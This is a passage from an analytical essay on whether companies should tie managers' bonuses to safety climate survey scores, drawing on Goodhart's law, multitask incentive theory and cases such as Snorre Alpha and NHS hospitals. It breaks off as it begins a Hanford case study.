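Staff see everything a company rewards, including what competes with safety. O'Neill and colleagues warn that competing incentives can undermine a company's safety efforts, especially when it tightens the rules for frontline workers but keeps the business targets that put them under pressure. If half of a director's bonus depends on output and a twentieth on climate, the crew may conclude that output matters more. They will also notice whether she asks why permits were missing or why the site's score is 69 per cent, and learn from her questions which of the two matters.

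Attaching money to safety measures may not add much. SHP (2022) describes interviews at an energy company that linked bonuses to injury-type measures. Nearly all interviewees thought the link made no tangible difference to safety. Some didn't see how their work affected the bonus, and people felt they had little influence over measures that tracked the absence of incidents. Interviewees also explained that safety was a value that nobody could incentivise.

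A supporter of climate targets could say that this company chose the wrong measure. A different measure may address the complaint about influence, but people would hardly find a score built from reverse-scored items and averages easier to connect with their own work. The objection to incentivising a value would apply to any measure. Interviews are also a weak test, since people may not know, or may not want to admit, that a bonus changed their behaviour.

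Studies of accidents are slightly more favourable to incentives. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found only two studies of economic incentives, the farm insurance study and one of workers at a transport company, where incentives did have an effect. The reviewers judged that there was limited evidence of a small to moderate reduction in accidents. As the review describes them, neither study involved paying anyone for a climate score.

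### How long a score predicts incidents

In the study by Bergman and colleagues, climate scores explained about 11 per cent of the variation between sites in more serious incidents, such as broken bones, in the month after the survey, but only 5 per cent over three months and less than 1 per cent over a year. For minor incidents, such as small cuts, the figure was mostly between 3 and 6 per cent for two years. These percentages allow for differences between sites, such as the hazards of their chemical processes, but they are rough estimates because the study covered only 42 sites. Disabling and fatal accidents were too rare to analyse.

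An annual target fits badly with how quickly a climate score loses its connection with serious incidents. If a company surveys its staff in January and pays the bonus in December, most of that connection has gone by May. Bergman and colleagues recommend surveying at least quarterly and possibly monthly. A company could then set its target on the average of four quarterly scores, which would also make a last-minute push before a single survey less worthwhile. But staff would have to complete four surveys a year instead of one, giving managers more chances to coach them.

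An overall average may also hide the most useful answers. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) looked separately at twelve items from a 2007 survey at 62 sites. Sites where more people agreed that routine housekeeping was good had fewer chemical releases the following year, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. Most other items did not correlate with later releases to a statistically significant degree. A manager whose target was the average of all twelve could meet it without improving housekeeping. An inspector can also check housekeeping by walking round the site.

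The greater difficulty is that these predictions come from surveys whose answers seem to have had few consequences. At the chemical company, site leaders received weekly counts of how many staff had responded, partly to make sites compete on participation. Bergman and colleagues describe no reward for a high score. Goodhart's law suggests that the link with incidents might have been weaker if managers' pay had depended on the answers, so the company's figures don't show how well a rewarded score would predict incidents.

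### The reply that every indicator can be gamed

Defenders of targets can concede much of this and still argue that a climate target should be compared with the manager's current bonus plan, which probably rewards output, rather than with a perfect measure. People also manipulate sales figures, budgets and injury counts, and companies keep using them because the alternative is to manage without figures.

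*Do incentives work?*, by Maslen and Hopkins, reports that companies had historically left indicators of major-accident risk out of their incentive schemes. Analyses of the BP disasters, the standard example, found that the incentives worked against process safety and recommended that companies include such indicators.

A plant manager might have to decide whether to shut a unit for a day to replace a worn valve. The lost output would reduce her bonus by an amount she can calculate, and the valve will probably last until the end of the year if she leaves it alone. Managers tend to favor measured goals over unmeasured ones in decisions like this. If her bonus also depends on how operators who know about the valve rate her commitment to safety, she has at least one financial reason to replace it.

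This is a good argument for giving process safety some weight in the bonus, but not for using climate scores in particular. The company could count overdue repairs to safety equipment, which an auditor can verify by looking at the equipment. It could also cut the output bonus, which would weaken the incentive to keep running without adding a new measure to game. People can game every indicator, but not necessarily with equal ease or equal damage. If operators start giving the answers their manager wants, the company may lose one way of hearing about the valve.

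The case for a target is stronger when the climate score is one indicator among several, sites are large enough for a reliable average, and surveys run more than once a year. Such a target doesn't have to involve pay. A chief executive who sets a level for every site and asks each month what the crews complained about is already giving safety the attention Schein had in mind. Supporters who also want a bonus need to show that it adds something to that attention, and the energy company's staff mostly thought their bonus did not.

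## The case for measuring climate but not rewarding the score

Like supporters of targets, people who would measure safety climate without rewarding the score want regular surveys and want managers to act on the answers. But they object to attaching any reward or penalty to the score. A site manager who surveys her crews to find out what is wrong has no use for flattering answers, but she benefits from them if part of her bonus depends on the results.

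This view fits a distinction that O'Neill and colleagues draw between measuring something to explore it and measuring it to transform it. A company explores when it checks, for instance, whether certain rosters go with more fatigue, and transforms when it uses the measure to motivate people to change the result. A climate survey is well suited to exploring, because it shows managers how staff perceive the changes management has made. But the two purposes are hard to keep apart, because people adjust their behaviour to any measure they think they may be judged on, even if the company only meant to learn from it.

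O'Neill and colleagues conclude that companies should design rewards carefully, but they don't argue against using them. In *Goodhart's / Cobra Effect*, Geraghty is more critical of surveys of psychological safety, which ask whether people feel able to speak up. He argues that an organisation that works towards the scores gets the opposite of what it intended.

### How a score rises without safer work

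A hypothetical site has 200 staff. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person has one overall view of safety there. That view is favourable for 120 staff (60 per cent), and the other 80 are critical or only lukewarm. The company's target is 75 per cent favourable.

People who think well of a company may be more willing to answer its survey, though the bias can run the other way if angry people are the keenest to answer. If 70 per cent of the 120 favourable people respond but only 40 per cent of the 80 critics do, the company receives 84 favourable answers and 32 unfavourable ones. The score is then 72 per cent (84 of 116), which is 12 points too high before anybody has tried to influence it. If eight of the critics who respond tick "agree" because it seems wiser, the score rises to 79 per cent (92 of 116), and the site meets its target although nothing there has changed. Three critics doing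 this would have been enough to reach the 75 per cent target (87 of 116).

The table shows some other ways to change the same site's score. Each of the last four rows starts from the 84 of 116 in the second row.

| What happens | Favourable answers | Answers counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody answers truthfully | 120 | 200 | 60% |
| Critics answer less often | 84 | 116 | 72% |
| Eight critics tick "agree" | 92 | 116 | 79% |
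| Twenty critics get no invitation | 84 | 108 | 78% |
| The analyst leaves out 12 neutral answers | 84 | 104 | 81% |
| Critics answer as often as everyone else | 84 | 140 | 60% |

The last row shows a problem with setting a target, because a manager who persuades critics to answer the survey gets the true score but loses the bonus.

Somebody has to decide whom to invite, and agency workers, recent starters and contractors' crews could each reasonably be included or left out. If the 20 uninvited critics are agency staff on nights, leaving them out looks like routine administration. It also raises the response rate from 58 to 60 per cent, which makes the survey seem slightly more trustworthy. A manager can also influence who answers among those invited, for example by giving the day shift half an hour and a quiet room while leaving the night shift to fill in the form in their own time.

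Coaching can be a plain request for good marks, or as mild as a supervisor reminding the crew, a week before the survey, of everything the company has done for them this year. Often nobody needs to ask, because workers may already worry about the consequences of a low score. A form that records trade, shift, age group and years of service may identify the only female electrician on nights, even if the survey is described as anonymous. If she thinks her manager's bonus depends on the result, she has more reason to worry about who will read her answers. A contractor's staff may worry about their own jobs if a low score could lose the firm its contract.

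A manager can also raise the score by choosing when to run the survey. A recent injury tends to lower the score, so she can gain a few points by postponing the survey after an accident. She could also run it just after a pay rise or before announcing redundancies.

The wording of the items also leaves room for gaming. A company that replaces "My supervisor stops unsafe work even when we are behind schedule" with the less demanding "My supervisor cares about safety" can expect a better score. O'Neill and colleagues warn that changes to a survey's format can make results from different years impossible to compare. This is true even if the new questions are better.

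The analyst also needs a rule for neutral answers. A worker who ticks the midpoint may have no opinion, may not understand the item or may be afraid to disagree. The analyst can count that answer as not favourable or leave it out. In the table, leaving out 12 neutral answers adds just over eight points to the score. Fear then helps the manager twice, because some workers who were afraid to tick "disagree" are also excluded from the score.

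How a site's results look also depends on what is reported and what it is compared with. Companies have a good reason not to publish results for very small groups, because colleagues could work out who said what. But if the minimum group size is ten, the complaints of a night crew of eight show up only in the site average. The benchmark can vary too. A site at 72 per cent might be below its sister sites, above the industry average and five points up on last year, and the manager will probably choose which comparison to present first.

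This argument is based on how surveys work, and evidence from real schemes is needed to show how often managers do any of this. But the example shows that gaming the score takes little dishonesty, because managers have respectable reasons for either choice in nearly every case. A manager who leaves out the night shift when there is no target mainly deprives herself of information, but a target makes the respectable reason for leaving it out easier to believe.

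### Why a bonus draws attention away from unmeasured work

A manager might meet a climate target honestly and still make the site less safe by neglecting work that does not affect the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard economic account of this problem. They wanted to explain why employers so often pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. One of their examples was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which supporters expected to make teachers work harder and opponents expected to make them drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever was on the test.

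In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks. Suppose a site manager can spend time raising the climate score, which the company measures, or finding out why permits go missing, which it does not. The company pays her a fixed salary plus α for each point on the score. In the simplest version, she finds an hour of either task equally hard. An extra hour of work then raises her pay only if she spends it on the score, so with any positive α, however small, she spends all her hours there.

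The argument for fixed pay depends on people working without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly put in a certain amount of effort and divide it as their employer asks. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he takes care, and a job done without care is worthless. On fixed pay, the builder divides his effort between speed and care. If he is paid a bonus for finishing on time, he puts no effort into care, and the owner gets nothing of value. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder doesn't mind an uncertain income.

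That result depends on two strong assumptions, that the tasks compete completely for the builder's attention and that the job is worthless without care. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula for the best bonus rate when one task is measurable, the other is not, and the employee does some of each:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is what the company gains from a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same gain for the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it. C₁₂ is the effect of one task on the burden of the other, and is positive if the tasks compete. The employee's dislike of risk is r, and the random error in the measure is σ².

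Suppose B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1 and rσ² is 0.5. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best bonus rate is 0.67. It falls to 0.36 if they compete moderately (C₁₂ = 0.5) and to 0.09 if they compete strongly (C₁₂ = 0.9). But if doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5), the best rate rises to 1.09, because paying for the measured task also encourages work on the unmeasured one.

The model does not settle the dispute over climate targets, but it shows that the two sides need to argue about whether raising the score and improving safety help each other. Supporters picture a director who walks the site to ask the night shift about its low marks and discovers the missing permits on the way. Critics picture a manager who spends an afternoon coaching a few doubters and uncovers nothing. The same bonus rewards both of them, and coaching is usually quicker. Holmstrom and Milgrom add in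 a footnote that if an employee can manipulate the measure and wastes effort doing so, the employer should weigh that waste against the real work the bonus encourages. By that reasoning, a small bonus may be justified, but a large one is hard to defend when a handful of answers can decide it.

A case study from a PetroChina oilfield gives some support for the worry about unmeasured work. Chen, Gao and colleagues surveyed 219 people in one frontline unit and carried out 75 interviews. The unit produced large numbers of hazard reports while major risks persisted. The researchers sorted employees into four types, including "reward-seekers" and "alienated experts", and concluded that a uniform appraisal system based on metrics created perverse incentives for all four. The study covered only one unit, and the problem there was with safety appraisal in general, not a climate score.

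### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The multitask model describes where effort goes, while Goodhart's law describes what happens to the measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that people use the name for several different failures. In each, someone relies on a measure that has tracked their goal in the past, but the connection breaks down when they try to improve the measure. They sort these failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants, and only the adversarial variant requires a second person with different aims.

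Regressional failure happens because every measure contains some error. If head office gives an award to the sites with the highest scores, it selects partly for good climate and partly for luck. Suppose that the true climates of small sites differ with a standard deviation of 0.20 on a five-point scale, and that a survey of 20 people adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.13. A site that scores 0.40 above average will typically have a true climate only about 0.28 above average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the one effect that nobody can avoid. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that Goodhart's law is about unexpected things going wrong, so ordinary error is arguably beside the point. That seems fair, but a site manager can still lose her bonus to bad luck.

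Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Among sites that score between 50 and 80 per cent, a higher score may well go with fewer incidents, but a site at 98 per cent isn't necessarily safer still. Two hundred people rarely agree that closely, and perhaps nobody there dares to disagree. A target of 98 per cent may therefore create a problem that a target of 75 per cent would not.

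Causal failure happens when the person using a measure intervenes to change it. Suppose that supervisors at well-run sites talk to their crews often because they want to know about problems, and that these crews rate safety highly. Head office notices the pattern and orders every supervisor to give a ten-minute safety talk before each shift. Ratings go up, since staff can now truthfully agree that their supervisor talks about safety. But the order has produced the talks without the curiosity that used to prompt them, so the talks and the higher score no longer indicate a well-run site. The score has been managed, even though nobody cheated and head office sincerely meant to improve things.

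In the adversarial variant, somebody's aims differ from those of the person using the measure. It includes the cobra effect, named after a story, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. A bonus for a high climate score gives the site manager a new aim, and coaching the crew on their answers is an easy way to achieve it. A bonus for improvement on last year is closer to the cobra story, because a manager can let complaints pile up one year, take a low score, and then deal with them in time for the next survey, so the reward can make the site worse for a year.

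Removing the reward, as the critics propose, would take away the main motive for adversarial behaviour. Random error would still affect any ranking of the sites, and the causal failure could still occur because head office could order the same talks after a survey with no bonus attached. To avoid these problems, a company would have to stop managing by the overall score and use the survey to find particular problems.

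The harm a company does by pushing too hard on a measure also depends on the size of the gaps between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further effort on the measure doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how common very large gaps are. When the distribution of gaps has a long tail, pursuing the measure can work against the goal.

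In a hypothetical company with 100 sites, staff at 95 sites answer the climate survey honestly, and those sites score between 50 and 85 per cent. At the other five, managers have frightened staff into giving scores of 95 per cent or more. The score may still be a rough guide to safety climate across the whole company. But if head office picks the five highest-scoring sites as models for the rest, it will pick the five where managers frighten their staff.

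Better design could remove some of these problems while keeping the target. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests keeping parts of a measure secret, choosing them at random or settling them afterwards, and using several measures together. He also recommends imagining how people would game a measure before using it. A company could, for example, ask 60 questions and draw the 20 that count towards the bonus after the survey has closed. This would stop a manager from working only on the items that count, but she could still ask the crew to tick "agree" for every question. Manheim points out that secrecy can damage trust and people's sense that a scheme is fair, which is a serious drawback for a survey that depends on trust.

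### What Hopkins and Maslen found in company bonuses

*Risky Rewards* (2015), by the Australian sociologists Hopkins and Maslen, is the fullest study of safety in bonus schemes, but only part of it supports critics of rewards. It examines the arrangements at eleven companies in hazardous industries, including oil, gas, chemicals and mining.

According to O'Neill and colleagues' summary of Hopkins and Maslen's book, chief executives at nearly all the companies received incentive payments far larger than their fixed pay. Most annual bonuses included a small percentage for safety, usually based on an injury rate, although some companies also required particular safety activities. The larger long-term payments depended almost entirely on financial results. Hopkins and Maslen judged that this made safety performance "essentially irrelevant" to what a chief executive earned.

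The companies also applied the safety criteria loosely. One rated its performance as marginally above target in a year with two workplace deaths and an injury rate well above the target level. The people who awarded the bonus made that generous rating, which supports Goodhart's remark that authorities with a target may not want to look closely at the result. Irwin and Colton's *Should health and safety performance be incentivised by a bonus?* (2021), a recruitment firm's review of the book, reports evidence that people "fudged" figures to bring them within the range that paid out. Critics of rewards would expect this, though these were mostly injury figures.

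But the same review describes a case where a bonus seems to have worked. One company added a safety element to the bonuses of its finance and commercial managers, who would not usually have one. They began to take a strong interest in safety, and others noticed. One participant explained that people believe a finance person who puts safety first, because finance controls the money. This is a second-hand account of one company, but it is the kind of effect that supporters of targets hope for. It might not work with a climate score, because a finance manager can approve the cost of a repair but has few dealings with the crews whose answers make up the score.

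In their article on the study, Maslen and Hopkins argue that if companies keep rewarding financial performance, they must also reward safety, above all the prevention of major accidents. Their outline of the book's chapter on rare catastrophes includes two ways to do this. A company could base part of the reward on indicators of how well managers control catastrophic risk, or it could defer bonuses for some years so that executives have a personal interest in what happens later. Reputability (2015), a blog on corporate reputation, describes their version of deferral as a trust fund that holds part of every senior bonus. The company could reduce the payout for a period after an executive leaves, in case problems come to light only then.

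Deferring bonuses has an advantage over a climate target, because managers cannot prevent a refinery explosion by coaching workers on their survey answers. But most badly run plants will not explode during the deferral period, so most careless executives would still receive their bonuses. Indicators of risk control would reveal poor management sooner, if good ones existed. Judith Hackitt, who then chaired Britain's Health and Safety Executive, wrote in her endorsement of the book that all the major hazard industries had a very long way to go in developing such indicators, whether or not companies linked them to pay.

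Maslen and Hopkins found that bonuses influence managers' priorities not only through money but partly through their need for approval and wish for recognition. If so, removing the bonus would not remove the pressure to score well, which is a problem for critics of rewards. Even without a bonus, a site manager whose boss reads out the scores at a quarterly meeting has a reason to want a good one.

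### Whether anyone would act on a private score

Supporters of targets reply that managers can easily ignore a private score. A manager whose bonus depends on output may read the survey report, agree that it is worrying and go back to the production figures. An accurate score of 60 per cent protects no one if nobody acts on it, so a slightly inflated 72 may be worth more if it leads a director to ask about permits.

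Critics can take their first answer from Holmstrom and Milgrom, who show that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. If the employer cannot measure the task at all, only the second option is available. A manager ignores the survey because she is paid only for output, so the company could lower the output bonus. She would then have more time for the crews' complaints and no reason to improve their survey answers. This answer is coherent, but it would sacrifice some of the output that the company presumably introduced the bonus to get.

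The company could also give easily measured tasks and other tasks to different people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does best to do this, with strong incentives for the easily measured tasks and weak incentives for the rest. A site might then pay its maintenance planner a bonus for finishing safety repairs on time and put the person who runs the survey on a fixed salary, so that this person would not earn more by inflating the score. This would not help much if the site manager, who has power over both of them, still had a climate target.

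Some companies use a minimum safety condition instead of a score. O'Neill and colleagues found one that paid no annual executive bonus if anyone had died or suffered a total permanent disability at work. This ties a large amount of executive pay to safety without rewarding the survey score. But the condition relies on a lagging indicator, and a small company may go years without a death regardless of how it treats its staff.

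The law can also give directors a reason to act on warnings in survey answers, whatever the overall score. Under Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, company officers must have a process for receiving information about hazards and responding to it promptly, and they can face fines or prison for failing in their duties. A director who did nothing about a survey in which the night shift reported working without permits could find that hard to explain later. The same legal risk may also tempt a cautious director not to ask about such hazards.

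The most practical answer is to hold managers accountable for what they do with the survey, as Medicare does when it gives hospitals credit for running one and acting on it. A company could require each site manager to discuss the results with the crews, choose some problems and fix them by a set date. People can game this too. O'Neill and colleagues warn that when companies count completed incident investigations, staff may do quick, superficial ones and choose easy remedies. They suggest sorting the resulting actions by strength, so that removing a hazard counts for more than handing out protective equipment. The same sorting would work for actions that follow a survey, and an auditor could check on site that the company had taken them.

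Head office would still need to know whether a site was ignoring its survey, and the obvious way to find out is to look at the score. A strict critic would keep the score at the site and send head office only the complaints and what the manager did about them. Head office would then lose an easy way to spot a site in decline and have much more to read. Managers would also learn which reports made a good impression. O'Neill and colleagues note that when a company counts reported incidents, people may submit spurious hazards to improve their figures. A manager who wanted to look responsive could similarly pad her reports with minor complaints that she had already fixed.

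## The case that a score cannot stand for culture

A third group thinks a company could keep its promise of anonymity, attach no consequences to the score, get an honest answer from every worker and still learn little about its safety culture. People who would measure climate without rewarding the score assume instead that the answers are useful as long as nobody has a reason to distort them.

### Assumptions that people rarely state

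The argument starts from Schein's model of organisational culture, which *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (Guldenmund, 2010) applied to safety. The model has a hidden core, which Schein called basic assumptions, and two layers that are easier to study, much like the three levels that Glendon and Stanton describe. Artefacts are what an outsider can observe, such as permits, meetings and behaviour on the job. Espoused values are what members say about how they work and what matters to them. In the definition that NOPSEMA quotes, Schein calls the basic assumptions "taken-for-granted, underlying, and usually unconscious".

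People can't report assumptions they are unaware of, so Guldenmund sees no use in asking a group's members about them directly. People notice such an assumption mainly when they meet a group that doesn't share it. A night crew that never wakes the manager may not think of this as a practice until someone joins from a plant where crews do. The original crew's questionnaire answers would reflect their espoused values instead. Most staff learn in their first week that safety comes first, so a high score may show only that they know the official answer.

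Survey answers can be too favourable even when nobody lies. NOPSEMA points out that people who think of themselves as good employees may forget the times they broke a rule to meet a production target. They may also overestimate how often they assess the risks before starting a job.

NOPSEMA gives a hypothetical example of an offshore facility where everyone who answers the survey agrees that they may stop work they consider unsafe. Incident reports show that people there have still kept production running during several leaks. Interviews reveal the reasons. The facility is hard to restart, every unplanned shutdown reduces everyone's annual bonus, and executives onshore press for production to resume. Some years ago, the company also fired a technician who had stopped production during a leak. People have come to assume that they should try to fix a leak before shutting anything down. The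 survey answers may be sincere, but they do not show how reluctant people are to use their right to stop work.

Guldenmund recommends finding assumptions like this one through a cycle of guessing and checking. A researcher collects artefacts and espoused values, proposes an assumption that would explain both, predicts a situation in which it should be visible, and checks whether it is. At NOPSEMA's facility, she might predict that the logs will show repair crews going out before anyone discussed a shutdown, even for large leaks. She can stop when more data adds nothing, a relevant group turns out to share the assumption, and the assumption is good enough to answer the question that prompted the study. Survey answers are part of the raw material, but on their own they may show only what people say, not why they say it.

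Guldenmund also sees a problem with group size. Individual answers contain a lot of random error, which averages out over many people. But the people who share a culture are usually those who work together, and there are often too few of them for the errors to cancel. Pooling several crews makes the average more precise but hides the differences between them.

Guldenmund also objects to the idea that a culture can be high or low. He treats the study of culture as value-free, because a group's assumptions show how it has adapted to its surroundings and the researcher's job is to describe them. Safety is not value-free, since nobody wants an unsafe workplace, and he thinks the two combine badly. A climate score runs from bad to good, so it must be a judgement of something, and he thinks it is mainly the staff's overall judgement of management. In the reviews he cites, about three-quarters of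 the analyses found a cluster of items about management whose answers tended to rise and fall together. A board may well want to know what staff think of management, but this differs from knowing the assumptions staff work by.

### The Snorre Alpha blowout

In 2004, Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas installation in the North Sea, had an uncontrolled gas blowout on the seabed. Nobody was injured, but the Norwegian Petroleum Safety Authority counted it among the most serious incidents ever on the country's continental shelf. About a year earlier, people on the installation had answered a safety culture survey, and the results were positive and showed no sign of serious trouble.

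Antonsen's *Assessing Safety Culture* compared the survey results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. The table is based on NOPSEMA's summary of the differences.

| Subject | Survey, 2003 | Investigation after the 2004 blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Rigorous | Not done, and poorly understood |
| Rules | People complied | Non-compliance was normal |
| Communication | Strong on safety | Poor climate for communication |
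| Priorities | Safety | Production targets |
| Incidents | People reported them, and the reports led to change | Many went unreported, and the organisation made limited use of the information it had |

Unstated assumptions may explain this. Someone who has never seen a thorough risk assessment may honestly rate the local version as rigorous. A crew that regards small gas alarms as part of the job won't think of them as incidents, so its members can sincerely agree that people there report incidents. For the same reason, survey respondents are least likely to mention their worst habits.

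A strength of Antonsen's design is that staff answered the survey before the blowout, so nobody could have adjusted the answers to fit what happened. But it covers only one installation, which attracted attention because something went wrong there. The investigators knew the outcome and were looking for failures, so they may have read ordinary lapses as signs of general decay. Practices may also have deteriorated in the year between the survey and the blowout. An inquiry concentrates on the people and decisions behind one event, while a survey average includes many people who had no part in it. Hindsight doesn't easily explain all five reversals, since whether people reported incidents is largely a matter of fact. However, NOPSEMA's summary lists only contradictions, so it doesn't show whether the survey was right about anything else.

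One case also can't show how often surveys mislead. Suppose that 10 of 100 installations are dangerous, and that a survey gives poor scores to six of them and to 18 of the 90 safe ones. One in four installations with a poor score is then dangerous (6 of 24), compared with one in 19 with a good score (4 of 76). That survey is well worth having, but anyone who studied a blowout at one of the four dangerous installations with good scores would find much what Antonsen found. Snorre Alpha is therefore a reason not to accept a good score as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that the score is worthless.

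### A second test at a helicopter squadron

Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) had an unexpected chance to repeat the comparison in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*. In 2013, a helicopter from a Royal Netherlands Air Force squadron struck a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing, a few weeks after a survey of the squadron.

Their questionnaire made the official answer harder to spot than a scale of agreement does. For each of 28 items, staff chose from five neutrally worded descriptions of behaviour, presented in random order. The descriptions matched five stages of maturity from Hudson's work, which also underlies the Dutch Safety Culture Ladder. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 members replied.

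On an item about breaking rules, 63 per cent chose the most mature description, in which the squadron trusts crews to recognise when a rule doesn't fit the situation. The accident investigators reported that the crew's several deviations from rules and procedures had led to the accident. Answers about balancing safety against the mission were also more favourable than the investigators' findings. But 87 per cent chose a description in which every employee can judge safety and act on that judgement, and there the findings agreed with the survey. The title's claim of inverse prediction therefore seems too strong, especially as it rests on one accident and on the researchers' own matching of findings to descriptions.

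On a second item about rules, 45 per cent of respondents chose a favourable description, but 32 per cent chose one in which people break rules in practice and management doesn't always keep its word when there is an operational advantage to gain. The researchers relied mainly on the most common answer to each item, because culture is what people share, though they reported the others too. A commander who saw only the most common answers would have missed a warning from nearly a third of respondents, even though the questionnaire had recorded it.

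Questionnaire results can also differ from other evidence when there has been no accident. In *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, Rolfsen (2012) describes differences between questionnaire and interview data in a 2010 assessment of the Norwegian National Rail Administration. He proposes that a questionnaire alone is not enough to assess safety culture.

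### Seeking problems and seeking reassurance

The harm a misleading score does depends partly on what senior people want from it. Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues studied this between 2010 and 2012 for *Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service* (2013), after the scandal at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust where very poor care had gone uncorrected. They conducted more than 300 interviews, spent over 650 hours observing wards and other clinical settings, and collected 793 sets of board minutes.

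They distinguished two ways of gathering information, "problem-sensing" and "comfort-seeking". Problem-sensing leaders actively look for weaknesses and go beyond the figures they have to collect. They might visit a ward unannounced, shadow staff or swap roles for a short time. Comfort-seeking leaders care more about outside impressions and want reassurance that all is well. They tend to use few sources and focus on showing compliance, and they may dismiss critical comments from staff as "whining".

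Problem-sensing and comfort-seeking are kinds of behaviour rather than types of organisation, and Dixon-Woods and Martin place them at the two ends of a spectrum in *Organisational culture*. At Mid Staffordshire, leaders believed the trust was meeting its standards while they neglected more than 900 staff incident reports about understaffing and other safety concerns.

A good climate score suits comfort-seeking. It is a single positive figure from the frontline, so a director can respond to one nurse's concern by citing the answers of 2,000 of her colleagues. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that comfort-seeking managers tended to blame quality problems on the behaviour and culture of frontline staff, while staff blamed weak systems, too few people and poor leadership. Even a poor score need not disturb a director who blames staff much, because the director can take it as proof that they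 need an awareness campaign. A director looking for problems would ask what the unfavourable answers were about, even if the score were 88 per cent.

Leaders who give up scores can still look for reassurance. For *Beyond metrics?*, Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods (2015) interviewed 107 senior people in the English health service about informal information, such as remarks staff make during a ward visit. The interviewees valued it but found it hard to tell a serious concern from everyday grumbling. Many waited until several people had raised the same issue, or checked it against the official figures. Martin and colleagues warn that these habits can give informal information the same limits as the figures. For example, when a nurse is the first to notice a new hazard, no one else can back her up yet, and the figures may not show it.

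### What climate researchers reply

Researchers who design climate surveys can answer that much of this criticism targets a claim they don't make. CSRA's *The Science of Safety Culture*, guidance from a research group at the University of Colorado, says there is no agreed scientific way to measure safety culture as a whole and that culture "can't ever be a percentage or ranking". It still recommends a validated climate survey for finding out what workers think, arguing that the results predict performance and show where to improve. Perceptions matter in their own right because people act on them. A fitter who expects her supervisor to punish her for stopping a job will probably carry on, even if she is wrong about him.

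Dixon-Woods and colleagues' own results support this reply. Hospitals where staff described a positive and supportive climate tended to have lower mortality. Where staff reported high work pressure, patients in a separate survey reported too few nurses and not enough support. These are associations, and the staff survey covered working life in general as well as safety. But if staff had been repeating the official answer, their responses would probably not have matched what patients said.

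The critics leave some room for surveys. Guldenmund compares a climate survey to a wet finger held up to find the wind's direction, and he regards climate and culture as different approaches to the same question, how much safety matters in an organisation. NOPSEMA accepts surveys as one part of a triangulated analysis. In its example of the right to stop the job, the unanimous answers became useful once somebody compared them with the incident reports.

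The reply defends the survey better than it defends the score. Managers who buy climate surveys also want them as an early warning, and accurate answers about perceptions aren't enough for that. If the investigators at Snorre Alpha were right, staff there sincerely believed things about risk assessment and reporting that weren't true. The distinction between climate and culture also tends to get lost before the results reach a board, particularly when the questionnaire has "culture" in its title, as AHRQ's does.

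### What this position forbids

Measuring climate without rewarding the score still allows head office to compare each site's score with the previous year's and report the figures to the board. Under the third position, a company may not present any of those figures as its safety culture or treat a good one as a reason to look no further. It could not put "safety culture: 82 per cent" in its annual report, rank its sites by culture or tell a regulator that a rising score proves the culture is improving. It could still show the board the answers to particular questions if it described them as staff opinions and compared them with other evidence.

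The argument also applies to scores that combine several measures. CSRA's *Measuring Safety Culture is like measuring a bowl of spaghetti and meatballs* compares what people think to the spaghetti, what they feel to the sauce, and safety activities to the meatballs, which are easy to count. It recommends measuring each ingredient separately and says it is a fallacy to treat the sum of the results as safety culture. The criticism of questionnaires mostly does not apply to the Dutch Safety Culture Ladder, but this objection does, because the Ladder's auditors add up points to decide which step a company's culture is on.

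A strict critic would drop the survey as well. NOPSEMA accepts that surveys are cheap and take little work time, but doubts that they are the best use of limited safety budgets. Companies already track how well many of their safety controls perform, and NOPSEMA questions whether a survey adds much reliable information.

Studying culture properly is much slower, however. CSRA thinks it would take months or years of immersive research in each organisation, which it considers impractical. Guldenmund also asks whether another researcher would arrive at the same assumptions, but doesn't answer. A director with 40 sites could probably study only a few of them this way and would need some way to choose them. A climate survey is a cheap way to choose, but she would have to include some of the high-scoring sites, because a site like Snorre Alpha would score high.

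## Whether scores with consequences are managed

A manager can raise a climate score without making the work any safer. Testing whether managers do this would ideally require an organisation with a financial stake in its safety culture, surveys repeated over many years, and outsiders who examined working conditions directly. A nuclear construction project at Hanford, in Washington State, comes fairly close. In 2012 the US Energy Department tied part of the contractor's fee to safety culture, and federal reviewers examined the project's culture or its surveys six times between 2011 and 2023. But the fee rewarded the contractor's safety culture programme rather than its survey score, so the case can only partly show whether managers raise scores this way.

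### The safety board's finding in 2011

The Department hired Bechtel National to design and build the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant, which is meant to turn radioactive waste from Hanford's underground tanks into glass. The Department's Office of River Protection supervises the work. On 1 July 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager on the project, raised safety concerns at a managers' meeting, including doubts about whether the plant's vessels would mix the waste adequately. The next day he was no longer on the project.

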